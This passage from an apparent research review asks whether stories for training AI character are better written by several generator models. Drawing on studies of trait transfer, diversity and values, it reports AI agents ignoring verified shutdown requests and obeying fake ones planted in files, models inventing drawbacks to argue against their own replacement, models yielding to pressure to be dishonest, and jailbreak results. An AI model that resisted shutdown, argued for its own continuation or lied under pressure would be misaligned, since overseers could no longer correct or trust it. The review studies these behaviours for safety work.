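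Shares alone can't predict a generator's effect, because the same amount of data can affect different students very differently. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from copies of the same model that favored a particular animal. The probability that the student named the animal rose by 9.1 percentage points on average in Qwen2.5-7B and not at all in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This probability often spiked and fell back during training, so the result also depended on when the researchers measured it.

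Yanagisawa and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no extra generators. Early in training, they penalized the student when its token probabilities moved away from the original model's, then gradually removed the penalty. When the training data was worked maths solutions, the penalty cut the average rise in the animal's probability from 3.3 points to 0.9, and the students kept nearly all their improvement at maths.

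The method is less obviously suited to stories, because a penalty on change could weaken the intended lesson along with the imprint. The type of penalty probably matters too, because Feng and colleagues found that some explicit penalties increase the transfer of hidden traits.

### Opposite traits may not cancel

In the averaging model, opposite biases in two generators cancel out. Zhao and Zhong (2026) ran a related experiment in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*. For each pair of colours, they told a Qwen model that it loved both, had it write number lists, and trained a student on the lists. The pairs included 50 whose colours shifted the model's internal activations in similar directions and 50 whose colours shifted them in opposing directions.

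Opposing traits often did not cancel out. In 58% of the opposing pairs, the student favoured one colour more, and the other less, than a control student whose generator loved two unnamed colours. This happened in only 22% of the similar pairs. The experiment is an imperfect guide to mixing, because a single generator held both preferences and expressed them in the same lists, and the researchers trained only one student per pair. But it does suggest that when two generators disagree, the student may end up closer to one of them.

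Related traits can reinforce each other instead. Zhao and Zhong also trained a student on lists from a generator that loved vermilion. When asked for its favourite colour, the student was about 50,000 times as likely as a control student to answer "red", but only about 1.2 times as likely to answer "vermilion". The probability of "red" had started very low. Across 30 sets of experiments with colours, animals and cities, some other trait gained more than the generator's own in 75% of cases.

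A mixture of generators could look more balanced than it is. Suppose three generators each write a third of the stories. One writes AIs that are serene about being shut down, another writes resigned ones, and the third writes relieved ones. A developer who counts these attitudes separately will think none of them dominates. But in all the stories the AIs do not much mind being shut down, and the student may learn that.

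### One source against four

Researchers have compared single generators with mixtures, though on text other than stories about AI. In an early comparison, *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to write textbook-style passages, blog posts and guides. They then pretrained 350-million-parameter models on real text plus about 5 billion tokens of synthetic text from either one generator or all four.

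Mixing generators slightly improved the diversity of the text and the student models' scores on common-sense benchmarks. Asking GPT-4o for several styles and a range of intended readers clearly improved both, and by more than mixing did. It therefore makes sense to vary the prompts before paying for more generators, at least if the aim is variety.

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) studied this in more detail in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They had models answer about 13,500 everyday questions and requests. In the single-source version, a Llama model wrote every answer. In the multi-source version, Llama and three models from other families each answered a random quarter. They used LoRA to fine-tune the student models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

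The table shows results for generators of about the same size as each student. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The two variety scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean less repetition of words and phrases. Self-preference is how much a student favours Llama's summaries of news articles over those by other models, with 0 meaning no preference. The last measure is the share of answers that were seriously harmful when the researchers combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

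| Measure | Student | Before training | One generator | Four generators | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text | 8B | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| | 70B | 5.94 | 5.86 | 4.42 | 3.68 |
| Variety within an answer | 8B | 75.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| | 70B | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Variety across answers | 8B | 55.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| | 70B | 58.4 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
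| Self-preference | 8B | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.159 | −0.013 |
| | 70B | 0.238 | 0.179 | 0.126 | 0.060 |
| Harmful answers to jailbreaks | 8B | 38% | 66% | 59% | 54% |
| | 70B | 14% | 22% | 29% | 48% |

Students trained on text from four generators did better on most measures of language than students trained on text from one. They predicted human text much better and repeated themselves less within an answer, but variety across answers improved only for the larger student. The range of meanings in the answers did not differ significantly between any of the versions, so mixing generators changed the students' wording more than the content of their answers.

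The number of generators may not have caused these gains. The single source was always Llama, which is also the students' own family, so moving from one generator to four also cut Llama's share of the text from 100% to about a quarter. That change alone could explain much of the difference. Among the small models, Llama's answers were the most repetitive, with an average variety score of 76, compared with 83 to 86 for Qwen, Gemma and Falcon. A corpus written entirely by Gemma might have done as well as the mixture or better.

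The self-preference results have the same problem. A student trained on fewer Llama answers may favour Llama's way of writing less, whether or not the other answers are varied. Human answers reduced the preference most, but they contained no Llama text and also came from many authors. Training students on answers from Qwen, Gemma or Falcon alone would have shown whether the reduction came from variety or from having less Llama text. For a developer whose own model writes all the stories, either explanation is a reason to add an outside generator, but only a benefit from variety is a reason to add three.

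The jailbreak results are the most worrying for teaching good conduct. With small generators, mixing reduced the 70B student's harmful answers from 64% to 40%. With the largest generators, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, mixing raised them from 30% to 51%. A Llama model judged which answers were harmful. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that each large model has its own way of deciding what to refuse, so a student trained on several gets conflicting signals, but they did not test this explanation. The generators were told only to be helpful, so giving them all the same detailed story brief might avoid some of the conflict.

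Giving each model the same number of prompts did not produce quite equal shares of the text. Among the small models, Falcon's answers averaged 165 tokens and Qwen's 254, or about 19% and 30% of the text. The effective number of generators was still about 3.9, so a developer can safely divide stories by count unless some generators write far longer ones than others.

### More generators for reasoning

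Research on mathematical and logical reasoning has varied the number of generators more directly. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on worked solutions from one to five generators, keeping the total number of solutions the same, and then gave every student the same reinforcement learning. Training on five generators' solutions beat training on one generator's on every benchmark, but the gains did not rise steadily with the number of generators. On one benchmark, the students with three and four generators scored 1.8 and 3.3 points below the student with one. Each condition had only one student, so gaps of this size may be due to chance. The single generator was Qwen3-14B, so the results also confound the number of generators with the amount of text from the student's own model family.

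The benefit of using several generators may appear only after reinforcement learning. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) compares two versions of a model for telecoms engineering, one trained with several generators and one with a single generator. After fine-tuning alone, the version with several generators scored lower on a maths test (68% against 72%) and on a test of reading network logs (42% against 59%). After reinforcement learning, it scored higher on both the maths test (75% against 65%) and the log test (75% against 73%). The developers credit the variety of generators, but they had also matched the generators to the subject matter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

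A plausible reason for the pattern is that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's approaches work best, and a student trained on text from several generators has more approaches to select from. This is a good argument for mixing generators when the goal is a skill that a test can score. It applies poorly to character, because a developer wants the student to respond consistently to situations such as being shut down.

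### Repeated rounds of training

The case for using more generators is strongest when models train repeatedly on model-written text. Hodel and West studied this with language models of 125 million parameters. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then generated new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the copies for the next round of training.

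A single model did best at first, because it was trained on all the data rather than a share of it, but it soon got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Over ten rounds, using four models gave the best average performance. With models of 350 million parameters, the best number was sixteen. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round barely changed the best number.

The right number of generators therefore depends on how many times models are trained on text written by earlier models. For a developer who commissions one set of stories and trains one student, these results give no reason to use more than one generator. They matter more for a company that has each new model write the stories for its successor, because small distortions could build up from one generation to the next. Even there, the exact numbers probably do not carry over, because the models in the experiment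 were copies that differed only in their data, each extra copy left less data for the others, and the test measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text rather than how they behaved.

### Choosing a number and shares

Three or four generators with roughly equal shares seem like a sensible starting point. Under the averaging model, they provide two thirds to three quarters of the benefit mixing can achieve. Tice and colleagues used six generators for their synthetic documents, so six is workable, but going from four to six adds little unless the extra two are unusually different from the rest. Finding generators whose biases differ would probably be a better use of the same effort.

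A developer should calculate the effective number of generators separately for each kind of brief. If four generators each write a quarter of the corpus but divide it by topic, the effective number is 4 overall but only 1 for shutdown stories, because one generator writes them all.

A generator with a very small share adds little diversity but may still pass on its habits. Adding a fourth generator with 5% of the corpus to three equal ones raises the effective number only from 3 to 3.3. In a set of 12,000 stories, that generator would still write 600, which may be enough for the student to learn a habit tied to a rare cue. If the developer doesn't trust a generator with a substantial share, it is probably better to leave it out.

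## Whether current models write differently enough

Mixing model families can only remove habits that the models don't share, so its value depends on how differently current models write. They differ in vocabulary and in the names they use most often, but their plots overlap a good deal, and researchers disagree about how similar their ideas are.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence that models write alike comes from short answers, not stories. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as a request for a motto or a product description. It describes the results for 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that encourage variety.

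The researchers compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 for identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Each model repeated itself heavily. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, and most pairs of models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with GPT-4o, so picking generators from different companies doesn't guarantee different writing. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little diversity if their training overlaps.

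Their main example is a request for a metaphor about time. When they mapped the answers from 25 models in two dimensions, they saw a large group that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 mostly newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Weavers appeared in 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. In 2,150 answers that Jiang's team shared with them, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

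The correction doesn't make the models look any more different from one another, because a single metaphor appearing in 80% to 90% of answers is more repetitive than two equal groups would be. But it suggests that a better prompt might bring out the rare metaphors, which the models can already produce. That would be simpler than mixing model families.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompts that, for example, told the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Claude could classify. However, the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

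### Why the baseline matters

Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they now describe these scores as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score far higher, because they share a topic and usually a format.

For a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. One answer might compare time to a river and the other might compare it to a thief. The ranges in the table reflect two methods of sorting answers by idea.

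| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | 20–32% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | above 0.8 | 61% |

Two models with a similarity of 0.75 look almost interchangeable compared with the first row, but only slightly more alike than two different ideas usually are, as the second row shows. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same request. The shared request doesn't explain all of it, because their pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

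The same problem affects another of Jiang and colleagues' results. For each request, they picked out the 50 answers most similar to one another from the 1,250 that the 25 models had given. These 50 came from about eight models on average, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign of convergence. The number would be one if every model wrote in a completely distinct way, and about 22, by Schaeffer and colleagues' rough estimate, if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows what number to expect from 25 people.

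A human baseline would help most, but neither team has one. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might rely heavily on that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers from online workers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much variety mixing models can add. They measured variety as one minus the cosine similarity, averaged over all pairs of answers. Across the 12 topics, this averages 0.19 within a single model and 0.34 for all 15 models pooled, so about 44% of the variety comes from differences between models. By the same arithmetic, four of the models chosen at random would reach about 0.31.

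These figures can overstate the benefit of mixing models, as the time metaphors show. More than half of the variety in that topic lay between models, yet four in five answers used the same metaphor, so much of the difference must have come from wording and format. For example, some models usually listed several metaphors, while OpenAI's models always gave just one. A mixed corpus could therefore score as much more varied on an embedding-based measure while containing nearly the same ideas.

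### Telling models apart

Classifiers, however, can almost always identify which model wrote a text, which suggests that models do write differently. Russell and colleagues' classifiers did this for stories. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did it for everyday chatbot answers, training a classifier on 10,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

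To find out what gave each model away, they altered the answers and trained new classifiers on the altered versions.

| Change to the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 97.1% |
| Remove punctuation and formatting | 95.1% |
| Also shuffle the words | 88.9% |
| Also shuffle the letters | 39.1% |
| Paraphrase with another model | 91.4% |
| Translate into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarize in one paragraph | 58.1% |

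Word choice is evidently a strong clue, since the classifier did well even with the words in random order. It can't be the only one, because accuracy stayed above 90% after another model paraphrased or translated the text. Accuracy fell to 58.1% on summaries, which is still far better than guessing. So the models also differ in what they include, but less than in how they express it.

Models trained on another model's text pick up these differences, and their style depends heavily on which model wrote that text. Sun and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen base model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma. A classifier could then tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In the reverse experiment, they trained a Llama and a Gemma base model on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. Accuracy at telling those two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50%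 expected from guessing.

A classifier choosing among four sizes of Qwen2.5 was right only 59.8% of the time (guessing would give 25%), so two models from one family will usually add less stylistic variety than two from different families. Assistants from four families were somewhat easier to tell apart than their base models (96.3% against 87.3%), perhaps because post-training gives each model a more distinct style. The gap could also come from the prompts, since the two groups wrote from different kinds.

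### How both findings can be true

A classifier can easily tell two models apart even when they write very similar stories, because it can combine many small, consistent differences. Suppose two models differ in 100 independent habits, such as opening a story with the weather, and each habit appears in 60% of the first model's stories and 40% of the second's. Checking one habit identifies the right model only 60% of the time, but counting all 100 does so about 98% of the time.

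Yet two stories by different models would differ barely more than two by the same model, matching on 48% of these habits on average rather than 52%. Mixing the models equally would move each habit to 50%, a small change even though a classifier can tell the two models apart almost perfectly. If both models also put a wise old mentor in every story, the classifier's accuracy would not change, and every story in the mix would still have a mentor.

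High classifier accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much mixing will help, and a direct measure of overlap is more useful. Sun and colleagues scored shared words on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that two answers to the same request averaged 0.66 if they came from the same model and 0.50 if they came from different ones. That is a worthwhile gain in variety of wording, but the scores don't measure variety of plot.

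### Plots

A story gives a model more room for variety than a metaphor does, but plots also repeat. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this. In 50 of them, the policeman told the man to take the second left, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark.

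The main experiment used 50 stories from Reddit and 50 plot summaries of television episodes. GPT-4 and Llama 3 wrote their own versions from the same prompts or opening sentences. Xu and colleagues cut every story into short segments and had a model write 20 alternative continuations from each earlier point in the story. GPT-4 checked whether the events of each segment appeared in those continuations. Segments with rarer events got higher scores, and the human-written stories scored much higher than the models' stories.

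For 40 of the prompts, the team looked for the events of Llama's stories in GPT-4's continuations instead of Llama's own. If the two models tended to write different plots, few of those events would have appeared and the originality scores would have risen sharply. They rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, while the human stories scored over 6 points higher than Llama's. By this measure, adding a second model would close at most about a tenth of the gap for the television plots and a quarter for the Reddit prompts.

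These fractions are rough because the averages depend heavily on how many events never recur. An event that appears in one of 20 continuations scores 3, while an event that appears in none scores 13.8. The human scores also measure how rarely a model comes up with a person's plot, not how much people's plots vary among themselves. The two models are now old, but the newer models in Russell and colleagues' study also resembled one another in plot and structure more than they resembled human authors, so the general pattern seems to have lasted.

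Studies of other creative tasks have reached similar conclusions. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared models with people on three standard creativity tests, one of which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. It concluded that models would draw writers towards the same average even if each writer used a different model. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but that ideas from different companies' models remained similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

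### Stock names and settings

Names and settings are easier to count than plots. Of the 20,000 stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected from four models, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. These were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian.

Each model had its own favourites within this small set. Claude Haiku 4.5 never mentioned a clockmaker or a baker, but it called 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Mixing models would make that title less common, but even GPT-5.4-Mini, which mentioned lighthouses least, mentioned them about 240 times as often as contemporary novels do.

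Training data may explain why unrelated models share these elements. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's public training data and found the 11 words in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in post-training. The words appeared in 8% to 11% of stories from the later stages, which reward preferred answers, but in 3% of stories from the first stage. Hamilton and Mimno think other developers probably used similar preference data. If so, a generator from another family could produce the same stock elements, although nobody outside those companies can check what data they used.

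Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured name repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. With no attempt to vary the names, this chance averaged 7.3% and ranged from 1.4% for one version of Qwen to 18.8% for a small Gemini model. The most common name was Elara, Elias or Leo in 13 of the 20 models and versions tested. Gemma 3 27B used Tiber most often.

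If k equal generators had no names in common, mixing them would divide the average chance of a matching name by k. Shared favourites reduce this benefit. A developer can also reduce name repetition without a second generator. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had each model write its story with placeholders, then suggest five sets of names with a probability for each. Choosing among the sets by those probabilities cut repetition by 89%. Rejecting names that had already become too common brought the chance of a match down to 0.4%. The full method used 3.3 times as many tokens as writing a story normally.

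Stock phrases may be harder to remove, because models share more of them. All 20 models used the most common opening for a mid-story sentence in the Spanish stories, and 19 used the most common one in the French stories.

A specific brief also makes stories more varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues normally required each story to include five given pictures or words in order. When they dropped this requirement, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and the rate of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%.

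### A pilot before buying stories

None of these studies used briefs about how an AI should behave, and developers keep releasing new models. A developer can answer the question for its own project with a small pilot before it pays for thousands of stories.

The developer would draw 200 briefs at random from the planned set and have every candidate model write two stories from each, with the same instructions and length limit. Four candidates would produce 1,600 stories, or about 4 million tokens at the average length of Anthropic's later stories. The good stories can go into the final corpus. The developer should first discard stories that ignore the brief, because they will make a model look original.

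People also need to write from the same briefs, with two writers for each brief. The developer should know these writers or be able to supervise them, given the trouble Schaeffer and colleagues had with online workers. If 400 human stories cost too much, a random sample of 50 briefs would still provide a usable baseline.

Three averages then matter, each taken over pairs of stories written from the same brief:

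- W is the similarity of two stories by the same model.
- B is the similarity of two stories by different models.
- H is the similarity of two stories by different people.

An equal mixture of k generators has an average similarity of W/k + (1 − 1/k)B. More generators bring this closer to B but never below it. The share of the gap between one model and human writers that mixing could close is therefore at most

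(W − B)/(W − H)

Suppose W is 0.60, B is 0.54 and H is 0.30. Mixing could then close at most 20% of the gap, and four generators would close 15%. If B were 0.40, those figures would be 67% and 50%, and mixing would be much easier to justify. If H were as high as W, the models would be no more repetitive than people on these briefs, so there would be no gap to close.

The developer should calculate these averages separately for wording, names and plot, because a good result for one may hide a poor result for another. Counting shared words is enough for wording, and the chance of a matching name is a suitable measure for names. For plot, Xu and colleagues' method is better than embeddings. They asked GPT-4 whether a story contained an event similar to a given one, ignoring details such as names. Its answers correlated with human judgements at 0.85, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity,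 although this test covered only 20 pairs. The model used as the judge should not be one of the candidates, since language models tend to favour text that resembles their own.

With two stories from each of four candidates, each brief yields 4 pairs of stories by the same model and 24 by different models. These pairs are not independent, so the developer should average within each brief first and then across briefs. If the difference between W and B typically varies by 0.1 from brief to brief, the developer can estimate its average to within about 0.014 from 200 briefs, which is precise enough for this decision.

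The developer should also calculate B for each pair of candidate models. Two models from different companies may be nearly interchangeable, as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen were in Jiang and colleagues' tests. If so, the developer can drop one.

Another useful test is to have the best single candidate write stories from the 200 briefs again with more varied instructions, such as a different narrator, setting or period for each story. If two of these stories differ as much as two stories by different models, the developer can get the same variety from one generator.

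## Whether current models hold different values

Two models can write very different prose and still have their AI characters make the same choices. For teaching good conduct, differences in prose matter less than differences in how model families respond to the situations in the stories, such as a shutdown order, a dubious request or a temptation to lie. Their responses are mostly similar on everyday moral questions, but they diverge on hard cases and differ a good deal on shutdown.

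Nearly all the evidence comes from models answering as assistants or agents. A model can write a character unlike itself, so these results are only a rough guide to its stories.

### Easy cases and hard ones

The largest comparison is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had models write requests that set them against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

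At least two of the twelve models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. The researchers designed these requests to force a choice, so ordinary requests would produce far less disagreement. Twelve models also form 66 pairs, which makes it easy for at least one pair to disagree.

The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the totals. Claude models most often stressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. OpenAI's o3 tended to refuse without explanation, while Claude models usually gave some. When a grieving user asked for a letter in the voice of their late father, three Claude models declined, although most other models did not treat the request as harmful. Stories these models write about refusal would probably differ in similar ways.

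Models from the same family also disagree. After removing near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues still had 9,245 requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed sharply. On biology requests, the two models differed mainly because Anthropic had added an extra safety filter to Opus.

Newer models agree more often on standard moral dilemmas. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 scenarios, from runaway trolleys to pandemic triage, to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. All five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, which implies a lone dissenter in about 15 scenarios and a three-to-two split in about six. Letting the models reason first raised the average to 6.7 pairs. The figure of 79 is rough because half the scenarios were variants of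 20 basic ones. A story corpus would probably contain more disputed cases, because developers choose situations where the right conduct isn't obvious.

### Agreement on average

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models share values. The researchers turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into multiple-choice questions, with each option standing for a different value, such as security or benevolence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each of ten values. The models' profiles were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair. Among 47 people, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

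Chance explains some of that contrast. Each person answered about 110 questions, while most of the models answered 15,000 in five different wordings, so the human profiles were much noisier. The average human profile correlated with the average model profile at 0.99. The models seem to have converged on roughly the priorities of an average person, so their similarity gives little reason for alarm.

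Models with similar averages can still disagree about particular cases. Two models could each choose the honest option in 60% of dilemmas but disagree on as many as 80% of them, if they were honest on mostly different ones. This is how Huang and colleagues can find near-perfect agreement while Zhang and colleagues find tens of thousands of cases where models disagree. A student model learns from individual stories, so these disagreements matter more than the averages when mixing stories from several model families.

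Tests of moral priorities give similar results. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) compared ten models from nine developers on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Sanctity ranked last for all ten models, and authority ranked first for eight. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to a survey with existing answers from a sample of Americans. Most models gave more weight than the Americans did to care and fairness and less to loyalty, authority and sanctity, but the weights differed systematically between developers. Each developer's larger models were further from the human answers. This is only weak evidence that preferences become more alike as models get larger, because models can become less like people without becoming more like one another.

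### Shutdown and replacement

Shutdown is a common subject for training stories, and models differ widely on it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work and had seven models respond. In one version, the agent could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. In a second, it couldn't check. In a third, the researchers hid a fake request in a file or query result that the agent was reading, so the right response was to carry on working.

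The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
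| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini both nearly always obeyed requests to stop that they could verify. When requests had no signature, Claude ignored almost a quarter of the real ones but obeyed only one fake, while Gemini obeyed nearly all the real ones and most of the fakes. If a story brief doesn't specify who sent a shutdown order or how the AI knows, Claude might write an AI that questions the order and Gemini one that obeys at once. Including those details would probably remove much of this difference.

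In tests based on real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the agent had confirmed the signature on the shutdown request. Agents often put the task first. Kimi, for example, delayed one shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. A model with this tendency could easily portray it as conscientiousness when writing a training story.

Models differ even more on whether they should be replaced. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by showing them test scores for a system in use and a slightly better replacement. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model argued for its own side both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 3.5% of scenarios and a version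 of Grok 4 in 77.7%. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. These models often invented drawbacks to switching when they played the current system and dismissed the same drawbacks when they played the replacement.

The reversals may occur partly because models argue for whatever role the prompt assigns, not because they favor their own survival. The result matters for stories either way, because a generator takes on this kind of role when it writes an AI that faces replacement.

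The rate also varied within families. It was 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2. Two versions of Qwen3-30B share a base model, yet the rate was 76.6% for the ordinary version and 33.2% for the one trained to reason. A developer therefore needs to test the exact version it plans to use and retest when that version changes.

### Honesty and self-description

There is less evidence on honesty under pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which about 83% of models yielded to pressure to be dishonest. Honesty varied significantly between families, even among models of similar size and accuracy.

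The wording of a test can exaggerate such differences. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) pressed models to give a pain score based on a transcript that contained no information about pain. Under one wording of the pressure, GPT-5.2's refusal rate fell to 18%, but the drop did not recur under two other wordings. Only Gemini-Flash and Llama-8B confidently invented scores under all three.

Many models give similar answers about their own nature. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) reports that Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models consistently denied being sentient when asked more than a hundred questions about consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) reports similar denials from Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, and says post-training is very likely the cause.

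Claude is an exception by design. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that Anthropic, in its constitution, asks Claude to remain uncertain about whether it is conscious. OLMo's developers gave it no such instruction, and it described itself in three inconsistent ways depending on how the researchers framed the question. A mixed corpus could therefore include some AIs that wonder whether they feel anything and others that are sure they don't. This would matter most for stories that centre on a character's inner life, like Anthropic's later set.

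### Shared mistakes

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers slightly more often, and more accurate models agreed more often even across companies.

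Random guessing is a weak baseline for judging shared mistakes, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, including people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, 130 in all, and adjusted for the agreement expected by chance. It also found that mistakes grow more alike as models improve. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions, which suggests that similar post-training contributes to it.

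Exam questions give little information about values, but Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted a post, and compared each rating with a human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because any error in the human rating affects both deviations. If biases in stories were as closely correlated, the averaging model predicts that four equal generators would leave about 74% of the variance of a single generator.

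### Shared ancestry

Models can agree because some of them learned from others. Distillation, or training one model on another's output, can carry habits from one company's models to another's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

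Models sometimes name the wrong company as their maker. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did so. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Those that named Anthropic included models from Mistral and ByteDance. *STEMMA* (2026) tried to confuse models about their identity, and those that named another developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

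A wrong name is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove distillation, because the web contains many copied chatbot conversations from which a model can pick up a name. A correct name proves even less, because developers can train a model to give it. In tests for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were easily confused about whether they were Claude, but four newer reasoning models nearly always named the right family.

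Comparing answers is a better test. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a link between the models. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that needs only forty one-word answers to questions such as "Name a fruit". It identified which of 94 models had written the answers with 92.5% accuracy, and a developer can also use it to check whether one company's model derives from another's.

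Two related families count as fewer than two because part of what they add is the same. In the averaging model, two equal generators whose biases have a correlation of r reduce the variance to (1 + r)/2. That is as much as 2/(1 + r) unrelated generators would achieve:

- With r = 0, they count as two.
- With r = 0.5, they count as about 1.3.
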